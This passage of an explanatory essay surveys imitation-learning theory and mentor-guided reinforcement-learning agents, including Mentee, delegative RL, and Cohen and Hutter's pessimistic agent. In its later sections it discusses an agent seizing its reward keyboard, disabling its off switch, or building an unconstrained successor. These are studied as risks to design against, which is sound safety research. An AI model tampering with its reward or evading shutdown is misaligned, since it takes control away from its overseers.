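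The result requires realizability, a mentor who doesn't act at random, and a clone that uses the same parameters at every step. If the clone learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic dependence on *T* returns, and DAgger helps as long as mistakes are recoverable. If the mentor varies her choices at random, as the travel agent did, and every step carries reward, the number of recorded runs may have to grow with *T*², and querying her during training does not help in general. The result doesn't cover the kart, whose controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and almost certainly could not reproduce a person's steering, so realizability failed.

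A more serious gap for cars and robots is that Foster and colleagues count any difference from the mentor's action as a slip. This makes sense for key presses or words, but a copied steering angle will hardly ever match exactly, so by that measure the imitator slips at almost every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow far faster than quadratically. Even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow in proportion to 1.05^*T* until it reaches a ceiling. That multiplies the error on the mentor's states by about 130 after 100 steps and by about 17,000 after 200.

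Simchowitz and colleagues' proof has something in common with Heaven or Hell. It uses two possible worlds, each with its own mentor, and the recordings don't contain enough information for the imitator to tell which world it is in. Each mentor's corrections keep her own world steady but would destabilise the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both worlds, because both settle down on their own, but it would copy either mentor poorly. Any simple policy that copies well enough amplifies its own small errors in one of the two worlds. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy the researchers tried.

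The imitator can weaken the feedback that amplifies its errors by committing to several actions at a time before it looks again. Policies that are random in more complicated ways can also help, as can demonstrations that stray widely enough from the mentor's usual path. But if the system may be unstable, so that disturbances grow unless someone corrects them, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in errors. This is a worst case and probably not the usual one. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the clone's performance relative to the mentor did not get worse on longer runs. Still, an engineer who does not know how the system behaves cannot tell from the recordings which case applies.

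### Crashes that cost nothing

Cohen and colleagues point out that all formal work on imitation before theirs concerns environments that restart, as do the experiments they review, including SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. Failures in these experiments also had minor consequences. When the simulated racing car left the road, the run ended, and a robot that dropped its ring got another. None of the experiments tested what happens when an agent can't recover from its first serious failure.

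Failures that do little harm also improve the warning systems. ThriftyDAgger estimates risk partly from episodes in which the robot was in control, including some that went badly. In a job where no such failure is acceptable, the estimate would have no examples of the outcomes that matter most.

There were also far too few trials to detect rare disasters. A robot that fails 18% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 15 times in a row, so the perfect score on the cable task doesn't rule out a failure rate that no surgeon would accept. SafeDAgger's mentor was a program that could take over instantly. Zhang and Cho also tried predicting trouble one second ahead, with similar results, but a car at 50 miles an hour covers 22 metres in that second, and a distracted person may need longer to take over.

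Plain cloning does avoid one of these problems, because only the mentor drives during training, so the learner cannot crash. Foster and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of a slip over a whole run. But the bound requires many independent runs under the same conditions, 10,000 in the example above. A company with one set of servers has a single run, already under way, and an imitator there must learn from the mentor while its own actions change what happens next.

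## Agents that leave dangerous exploration to the mentor

To do better than its mentor, an agent has to find out which actions bring more reward, usually by trying them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under one assumption about its environment, an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually behaving optimally ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They proposed an agent that leaves exploring to a mentor. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy had earlier proposed such an agent for a simpler setting.

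### Optimal in the end

The standard that leads to this result is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They considered agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and give less weight to later rewards. A policy's *value* at some point is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious errors forever as long as they become rare.

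The class here contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds that never restart and worlds whose rules change. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can meet the strong standard in all of them without sometimes acting at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that meets the standard by exploring at random times, and more often when it expects to learn more.

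Like Hutter's gentler standard, this one counts an agent stuck in hell as a success. An agent might seem able to meet such a lenient standard without much danger.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment contains no "heaven", every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event here is a set of histories. It is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability above zero. Otherwise it *becomes inaccessible*, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it.

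The title comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. It could even mean that you, if shown the history, would probably say the agent seemed to have been destroyed.

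An agent is *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible. A person or an autopilot has to lose a great deal of ordinary ability before self-destruction becomes impossible, though incapacitation would be no loss for a chess program. Cohen and colleagues point out that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the means.

The theorem applies to more than the agent's own survival. For example, if the event is "the agent floods the town", the agent either floods the town or loses every opportunity to do so. People in the town would prefer the second outcome, but the theorem provides no way to ensure it.

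The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. The assumption is mild because it still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Designers could violate it by promising the agent near-perfect rewards forever, but an agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy.

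### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant, and one possible plan is to hold a certain valve open for five steps. The agent has done this three times and never does it again, although it keeps getting the chance.

Imagine a second world that behaves like the real one until the agent completes the plan a fourth time, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent never completes it a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world, whenever the agent is one step from completing the plan, the best available value is 1. The agent's own value stays below 1, because the real world never gives rewards of 1 forever and the agent never takes the step that would bring them in the second world. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second world. This contradicts the assumption that it would be, since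 a computer could calculate that world's probabilities.

This argument requires that the agent is infinitely often one step from completing the plan, so the proof starts with one-step plans and moves on to longer ones. For example, if the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from the imagined heaven. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

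Some of those plans may be fatal. If one of them destroys the agent at least 1% of the time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it will make infinitely many attempts. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent will also eventually be destroyed if opportunities for destruction keep arising at a steady rate.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

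The theorem doesn't specify when destruction comes, so an agent could do years of useful work first. It also depends on the agent treating every computable world as possible. In the discussion under Cohen's post *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal agent*, one reader objected that the laws of physics are not going to change tomorrow, so a real agent does not need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that under more realistic uncertainty, an agent must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction. A narrower class of worlds could let the agent avoid many fatal experiments, but somebody would have to know which experiments to rule out, which again requires a list of catastrophes.

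### An agent that stops exploring

Some agents don't have this problem. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gives some prior weight to every computable world and maximises the reward it expects under its current beliefs. It may stop exploring once it expects more reward from acting on what it already knows.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. Button 0 always pays 0.5. Button 1 either never pays or starts paying 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to button 1 never paying and 1/4 to it paying from the start, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying button 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries button 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another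 attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent always presses button 0 from then on and won't find out if button 1 starts paying at step 150.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not just to build agents like AIXI. Cohen answered that almost any policy is optimal under *some* prior, so optimality does not ensure a sensible balance between learning and safety. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

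Rohin Shah argued that an agent with a good model of the world can explore safely by trying only things it is confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is sure they won't poison him. This is reasonable, but his confidence rests largely on other people having eaten those foods before him. An agent without a record of what others have safely tried needs someone to provide one.

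### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that has a prior over all computable worlds and another over policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it defers to the mentor with some probability. Otherwise, like AIXI, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. It calculates how far it expects its beliefs to move if the mentor takes control for *m* steps, measured by the KL divergence of the later posterior from the present one. In the greenhouse example, the agent gave equal weight to two models of what happens when the vent is open on a cold night. If it knows that the mentor will open the vent, it expects to gain about 0.21 nats from one night. After two nights on which the plants survive, the expected gain falls to about 0.09 nats.

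Mentee combines these estimates for stretches of every length:

β = Σ 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) × min{1, (η/*m*) × *G*(*m*, *k*)}.

β is the probability of deferring, and η is a constant that sets how readily the agent defers. The sum runs over all lengths *m* = 1, 2, 3, … and, for each length, over *k* from 0 to *m* − 1 (or as far back as the history goes). *G*(*m*, *k*) is the information the agent expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps under the mentor. Including these earlier estimates keeps β up throughout a promising stretch, so the mentor has a real chance of staying in control long enough to reveal something that takes many steps to see. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1.

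Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β tends to zero and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They assume that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the agent's discounting gives it a bounded horizon. Finite entropy means that there is only a finite amount to learn. If β kept rising above some fixed level, the mentor would keep taking over for informative stretches, and Mentee would learn an infinite amount. This is impossible, so β must tend to zero. Once the information runs out, Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, so if it were doing worse than the mentor, it would notice and change its policy.

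#### A safe explorer that can still gamble

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees make only Mentee's exploration safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself while pursuing reward because it has generalised badly.

In the greenhouse, for example, suppose the mentor never switches off the heating and Mentee has learned this. Deferring would then teach Mentee nothing about the heating, so β can fall to zero while Mentee is still unsure whether switching it off would kill every plant. Say that leaving the heating on has a value of 0.8, and switching it off has a value of 0.9 if this is harmless and 0 if it is not. If Mentee thinks there is a 90% chance that it is harmless, the expected value of switching it off is 0.81. This is higher than 0.8, so Mentee switches off the heating without asking the mentor first, even though it thinks there is a 10% chance that this will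 kill every plant.

The performance guarantee would still hold if all the plants died. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor who took over after the plants had died could do no better than Mentee.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor did. It also earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps.

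A mentor that moves at random is easy to outperform, and the comparison left out AIXI, the obvious rival, which might have stopped exploring on its own. The full version of Mentee is also uncomputable, and Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists how uncomputable it is as an open problem.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes much stronger assumptions and gets a much stronger result. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent considers *N* hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves.

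The mentor must be what Kosoy calls *ε-sane*. In every state, she never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and she takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. She can be quite bad at the job, since if ε is 0.01, she might choose the best action only one time in fifty.

The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state according to *every* hypothesis it still holds. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. If any hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take it, the agent delegates, letting her act instead. The agent then updates its beliefs and discards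 any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

This agent consults its hypotheses about the mentor, so it can sometimes take an action without having seen her take it in the same state. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen her do so in that state. Suppose a warehouse robot knows that either the left lane is safe in all 1,000 aisles and the mentor always keeps left, or the right lane is safe in all of them and she always keeps right. After delegating to her once, the robot can drive alone in every aisle.

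Discarding unlikely hypotheses stops one far-fetched possibility from making the agent delegate forever, but the agent might discard the true hypothesis, which would make its safety check worthless. The probability of this is at most η(*N* − 1), which is 0.9% for *N* = 10 hypotheses and a discard threshold of η = 0.001.

#### The bound

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than against the mentor, and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. If γ is the discount factor and close enough to 1,

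regret < *C* × [*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + *A*) × (*t* + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where *C* is a constant, *A* is the number of actions and *t* is roughly the number of steps' worth of reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. The agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Making it 10,000 times longer divides the bound on regret by ten and multiplies the number of delegations by about ten, so the mentor handles a shrinking share of the work.

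The number of delegations is limited because the agent starts with only ln *N* nats of uncertainty and learns something from each one. It learns by watching the mentor act, since it delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what she might do.

The bound is a proof of principle rather than a practical assurance. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.01, *t* = 10 and *C* = 1, it guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the horizon is longer than about 6 × 10¹⁹ steps, which would take nearly two million years at a million steps a second. A real agent might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that it would.

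#### Beating the mentor

Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor because it learns from her which actions are safe and learns from the rewards which of those are best. Suppose there are ten slot machines, all safe, and one pays out 90% of the time while the others pay out 10% of the time. A mentor who picks machines at random is sane for any ε below 0.1, and she wins 18% of the time. An agent that always delegates does no better, however long it plays. Kosoy's agent learns that every machine is safe, finds the one that pays best and keeps playing it, so its win rate approaches 90%.

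Mentee can also beat its mentor, as it did on the grid, but it is guaranteed only to match her. Kosoy can guarantee near-optimal reward because in every state the mentor sometimes takes the best action, so that action never counts as unsafe under the true hypothesis. If the best action were one the mentor would never take, the agent would have no such guarantee.

#### A mentor who is never wrong

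The sanity requirement is nonetheless weaker than the one in the earlier theory that *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* was meant to improve. That theory required the optimal action to be the mentor's most likely choice.

Safety is the harder requirement. The mentor must have *zero* probability of taking a ruinous action, so a surgeon whose hand slips once in a million operations does not qualify. This must hold in every state, including states that the mentor would never have reached by herself. An administrator who might wipe a disk without realising that its backups had become unreadable therefore fails, even if she would never have brought about that situation alone.

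Kosoy's bound also assumes a finite number of states, a restriction that Plaut and colleagues later removed in their own regret bound. They describe Kosoy's bound as growing with the number of states, although that number does not appear in it. The bound does include the number of hypotheses, which could be enormous in a complicated world.

*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, acknowledges that the models rest on many unrealistic assumptions. It also mentions two extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper. In one, the agent avoids states in which someone, possibly the mentor herself, has tampered with its rewards or advice. In the other, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not handle alone, which the strict definition of sanity does not allow for.

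## A reward-seeking agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Mentee would switch off the greenhouse heating for a slightly higher expected reward, at the risk of killing every plant. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, proposed in the same year, can be made to leave the heating on. It also seeks reward, but it judges every plan by the worst of the world-models it still considers plausible. A single number, β, sets how pessimistic it is.

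### Choosing by the worst case

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It then calculates the value of each possible policy in every model it kept. A policy's lowest value across these models is its *pessimistic value*, and the agent picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest.

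Suppose the greenhouse agent could try a new fertiliser and has three models of what would happen. The usual fertiliser has the same value in all three.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of new fertiliser | Value of usual fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Poison | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The new fertiliser has an expected value of 0.87, so an agent that maximised expected reward would use it. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent uses it too. The "excellent" and "good" models have a combined weight of 0.9, which exceeds β, so the agent ignores the "poison" model and gives the new fertiliser a pessimistic value of 0.9. With β = 0.95, the agent must also keep the "poison" model, so the pessimistic value of the new fertiliser drops to 0 and the agent stays with the usual one.

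An agent that kept every model could hardly do anything, because a rich enough class of models contains, for each action, one in which that action ends in disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

Without help, the more cautious agent would never find out whether the fertiliser was poison, so Cohen and Hutter have the mentor do the exploring. Before each action, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a hypothesis about the mentor's policy, each according to its posterior weight. It calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

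Suppose the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the mentor would use the new fertiliser. With β = 0.95, the agent's own pessimistic value is 0.6. With probability 0.3, it draws a mentor who uses the new fertiliser and a world in which it is excellent. The mentor would then do better by 0.4, so the agent defers if the random amount is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. With probability 0.15, it draws the same mentor and the "good" world, where she would do better by 0.3 and the agent defers 15% of the time. Altogether, it defers on about 8% of steps. If the mentor then uses the fertiliser and the plants thrive, the "poison" model loses its weight and the agent can use the fertiliser without deferring.

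### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee much like Mentee's. If the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 the agent queries the mentor less and less, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

The proof relies on the fact that, in Bayesian learning, a model's predictions must converge to the truth if its weight doesn't fade to zero, at least for the actions the agent takes. After some time, every model the agent keeps correctly predicts the results of the agent's policy, so the worst case among those models is close to the truth.

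If the agent keeps reaching positions from which the mentor would do noticeably better, the sampling rule gives her control with at least some fixed probability, sometimes for several steps in a row. The agent learns to predict what happens when she acts for one step, then for two, and so on. If her advantage came from rewards within those steps, the agent would see this and act as she does. So her advantage must always come from rewards further ahead than the agent has learned to predict. Because the agent discounts later rewards, those far enough ahead are worth almost nothing, so the advantage can't persist.

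What pessimism adds to this guarantee is a limit on what the agent will do while it is learning and afterwards.

### Probably respecting precedent

Take an event E that has never happened, such as the destruction of the last readable copy of a company's data. Cohen and Hutter's Probably Respecting Precedent theorem concerns the first time that E happens. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

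the agent never takes the action that first causes E, however long it runs. Either the mentor takes that action or E never happens. In the formula, μ is the true world and w(μ) is its prior weight.

c_E is the prior weight of an imaginary world, μ_E, divided by the prior weight of the true world. μ_E is identical to the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Before E happens, the two worlds give every observation the same probability, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. In the Bayesian form of Heaven or Hell, this kind of tie was a problem because the agent couldn't learn which world it was in. Here it protects people, because years of good results can't remove the agent's suspicion that E would make every later reward zero.

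As long as the agent keeps μ_E among its plausible models, any policy that would cause E with its next action has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore does not cause E. It follows another policy with a higher pessimistic value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so it must keep μ_E whenever μ_E's weight is at least 1 − β. The protection can therefore fail only if the true world's weight drops very low and μ_E's weight drops with it. Bad luck can make the truth look improbable, but the probability that the true world's weight *ever* falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%, and the same rule holds for any other fraction. Cohen and Hutter compare this to buying a share at a fair price and selling it only if its price rises a hundredfold. If that happened more than 1% of the time,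 the buyer would expect a profit, which is impossible in a fair market.

Nobody has to recognise E, define it or even think of it, which addresses their objection to human overseers. The administrator in the earlier example might approve every step that led to the loss of the backups, but the pessimistic agent would hold back from the step that made the data unrecoverable, provided that μ_E for that event had enough weight.

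Cohen and Hutter call one corollary of the theorem "don't do anything I wouldn't do". Let E be the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would have zero probability of taking in the same position. The mentor will never set a precedent for E, so the probability that the agent ever causes E falls to zero as β approaches 1.

This is most useful when the mentor is a program, because a human who occasionally slips has some chance of taking almost any action. The theorem also covers events that the mentor hasn't caused yet but might one day, so it doesn't require their probability to be exactly zero.

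### How close to 1 is close enough?

Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 0.1, c_E is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. In 99% of runs, the true world's weight stays above 0.001, so the weight of μ_E stays above 0.001 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. To be sure of keeping μ_E in those runs, the agent needs 1 − β to be no larger than that, so β must be about 0.999999999.

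The figure of 2⁻²⁰ is generous, because under a prior that halves a world's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, it allows only 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, to specify E and the loss of reward that follows. If a model already tracks which backups are readable, a description of their destruction can reuse that part of the model and needs fewer extra bits, but pointing to the right part also takes bits. If E needs 1,000 bits, about a sentence of text, then 1 − β has to be around 10⁻³⁰⁴.

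More experience can increase w(μ). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, then using the resulting posterior as the prior. But this would gain at most a factor of ten in the example, and it can't change c_E.

In the proof, protection against any event fails because the weight of the true world has dropped too low. Since the reason is the same for every event, a β that works for one event also works for all events with at least as large a c_E. The 1% chance of failure covers all these events together. Designers can therefore choose a level of complexity instead of listing catastrophes. They would still have to know how complex the worst catastrophes are, and no one knows how to measure that for a real agent.

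### When everything is new

Every moment is literally unprecedented. For example, the agent has never taken its ten-thousandth action before, and in one of its models all reward ends when it does. At that step, every available action has a pessimistic value of zero, so an agent without a mentor would have no reason to prefer one action to another and might do anything.

The pessimistic agent defers to the mentor, who takes the ten-thousandth action. The next reward is above zero, which refutes the model in which rewards had ended, so the agent carries on. The agent can start using new tools or working in new places in the same way, after the mentor has acted first and set a precedent.

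This works only if the designers keep every real reward above some fixed positive number. Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value of every policy is then zero on only finitely many steps. That number could still be enormous. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that, under a prior that covers all computable worlds, an agent's confidence that its rewards will never collapse can grow more slowly than any computable function.

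The mentor also has to set precedents for harmless novelties. A β high enough to cover every event that takes 20 bits to describe could cover about a million events, most of them trivial, and each additional bit doubles the number. The agent will not encounter them all, but the theorem does not give priority to the dangerous ones.

### Tampering with the reward

Pessimism may also help at much lower values of β, when the agent has ordinary reasons to suspect that an action is bad. Cohen (2023) argues in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* that, under several assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably have the incentive and the ability to interfere with its own reward, with catastrophic results.

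Suppose people type in an agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent could explain its rewards by how satisfied the people are, or by which keys get pressed, no matter who presses them. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the people control the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent maximising expected reward could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that took both explanations seriously would assume that seizing the keyboard would leave the people dissatisfied and the reward low.

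Cohen and Hutter call this an informal argument and say that reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard than worrying ones. Still, β might not need to be as high as 0.999999999 in every case, because the model in which the people's satisfaction matters is a natural explanation of the data and so probably has substantial weight.

They also prove a related corollary about plans. With the same probability as in the main theorem, an unprecedented event can't raise the agent's pessimistic estimate of its reward, because that estimate includes no reward after the event. If nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, for example, the agent has no reason to include disabling it in a longer plan.

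### The limits of precedent

The theorem gives no protection against E once E has happened. If the mentor crashes a car once, "a crash" has a precedent, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about whether the agent will cause another. A narrower event such as "a crash on a motorway" may still have no precedent, but it takes more bits to describe, so protecting against it requires a higher β.

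If the agent opens a valve today and the town floods next week, opening the valve may have no immediate effect that counts as E. Designers could instead define E as taking an action that makes a flood probable. E would still be a set of histories, but deciding whether a history belongs to it would mean forecasting a flood, and the theorem requires that this decision can be computed quickly enough.

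This requirement comes from how Cohen and Hutter define the class of models, which contains every world that a program can simulate within some limit on time and memory, such as polynomial time. A program for μ_E has to simulate the true world and check at every step whether E has happened. If the check takes too long, μ_E isn't in the class, and the agent never considers it.

The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is in the class. Cohen and Hutter say this assumption is innocuous for a large enough class, such as every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. They may be right, but a larger class makes the computation even less tractable.

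Planning takes an enormous amount of computation, even with a short list of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent by considering every possible future up to a certain length. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, it has to look 459 steps ahead to estimate values to within 0.01. With only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁵⁹ such futures, or about 10⁴¹⁴. They present the agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations, and acknowledge that it is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

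### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, plans using ordinary expected value instead of the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. It defers to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower. It also lets a mentor take over at random times, less and less often.

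Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one has a guaranteed rate of learning. Over the first *T* steps, the expected number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than *T*^(2/3).

The safety result depends on K, the number of bits in the shortest program that can recognise E. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E until a mentor has. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the mentors would have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent could do so when acting by itself.

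This agent can also require a large number of queries. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of safety deferrals is at most L × ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With L = 2²⁰, w(μ) = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 240 million. A mentor answering one query per second without a break would need nearly eight years to answer that many. The true number could be far smaller, but each extra bit of complexity in E doubles the bound.

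Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable either. They also worry that it might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who took over the original agent might then be unable to stop the new one.

### Learning to be pessimistic

In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen sketches a version that developers could train. One learner, the adversary, is trained to build a world-model that makes the agent's future rewards as low as possible while still predicting the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model does. The agent then practises in that simulated world. If the training data contain many lies that people caught and punished, the adversary can construct a world in which every lie is punished, including subtle ones that no human would notice. The agent can try those lies there and learn to avoid them.

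The adversary may also find a plausible way for every useful action to end badly. Cohen suggests adding examples of actions that turned out well, or being pessimistic only about particular questions. For example, an agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but not about whether God punishes people for taking ferries. The second suggestion is sensible, but somebody must choose the questions, which brings back part of the problem of listing catastrophes.

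A learned model can also be wrong where the agent most needs it to be right. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example that we can apply to an agent with two possible actions at each of 20 steps. Every sequence of actions has a 50% chance of earning a reward, except one, which has a 25% chance. The learned model is correct except that it predicts a 75% chance for that sequence. If the training data come from random actions, the sequence appears about once in a million runs, and the model's KL divergence from the truth is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. An agent that plans with this model still chooses the bad sequence every time.

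A pessimistic agent should distrust a sequence it has hardly ever seen. But in a practical system, that distrust would also have to come from learned models, which can be wrong about rare histories too. Suwandi proves that after a history with probability *p*, the KL divergence over the rest of the run can be as large as the average divergence divided by *p*, so after a history that occurs once in a million runs, it can be a million times the average.

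Suwandi also shows that copying the ideal agent's decisions about when to defer doesn't guarantee that the actions an agent takes on its own are safe. In one example, the ideal agent and its approximation both decide to act alone but choose different actions. In one of two possible worlds, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximation always fails, because the ideal agent happens to break a tie correctly for that world. The results are reversed in the other world, so the example doesn't show that the approximation is worse overall.

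### Could it do better than a person?

The pessimistic agent improves on simple imitation only if it outperforms its mentor. Cohen and Hutter have no general proof that it does, but they argue informally that it should. With β close to zero, the agent uses only its most probable model and plans almost optimally according to that model. People don't seem to act optimally, so this agent should do much better than they do on most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than people.

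Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. They answer, with some hesitation, "very often", so an agent with β = 0.99 would have plenty of room for improvement. But if safety requires a β of 0.999999999, the relevant patterns are those with less than one chance in a billion of being a coincidence, and people probably miss far fewer of them. Exploiting a pattern may also require doing something unprecedented. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't achieve an outcome that requires superhuman performance if its mentors can't achieve it first.

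Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent outperforms its mentor in a toy example. At each step, the agent chooses heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so she earns 3/4 on average.

The agent must eventually do at least as well as the mentor from every position, including when it is about to choose tails. If it alternated, starting with tails, its value with a discount factor of 0.9 would be about 0.737, less than the mentor's 0.75, so it must make up for each tails with extra heads soon afterwards. Cohen and Hutter prove that the long-run proportion of heads stays above one half for every β below 1. They had wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it does not.

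But the agent can't just choose heads from the start, because twenty heads in a row has never happened before. If β is high enough to cover that event, the twentieth heads will almost certainly have to come from the mentor's coin.

The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the theorem. Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or one with a slight bias towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor, who flips a fair coin, made every choice, E would probably never happen. With the agent, it happens with probability 1. Yet if β is high enough, the agent almost certainly doesn't make the choice that first causes E, so the mentor must make it. Her coin lands on heads after the agent's preference for heads has already produced most of the evidence for a bias.

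If E were a catastrophe, it would have happened even though the agent respected precedent. The mentor would be like the safe driver who has to take the wheel halfway round a wet bend. To keep E as unlikely as it was with the mentor in charge, the agent would have to choose heads about as often as she does, and give up the extra reward.

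## An imitator that acts only where its models of the mentor agree

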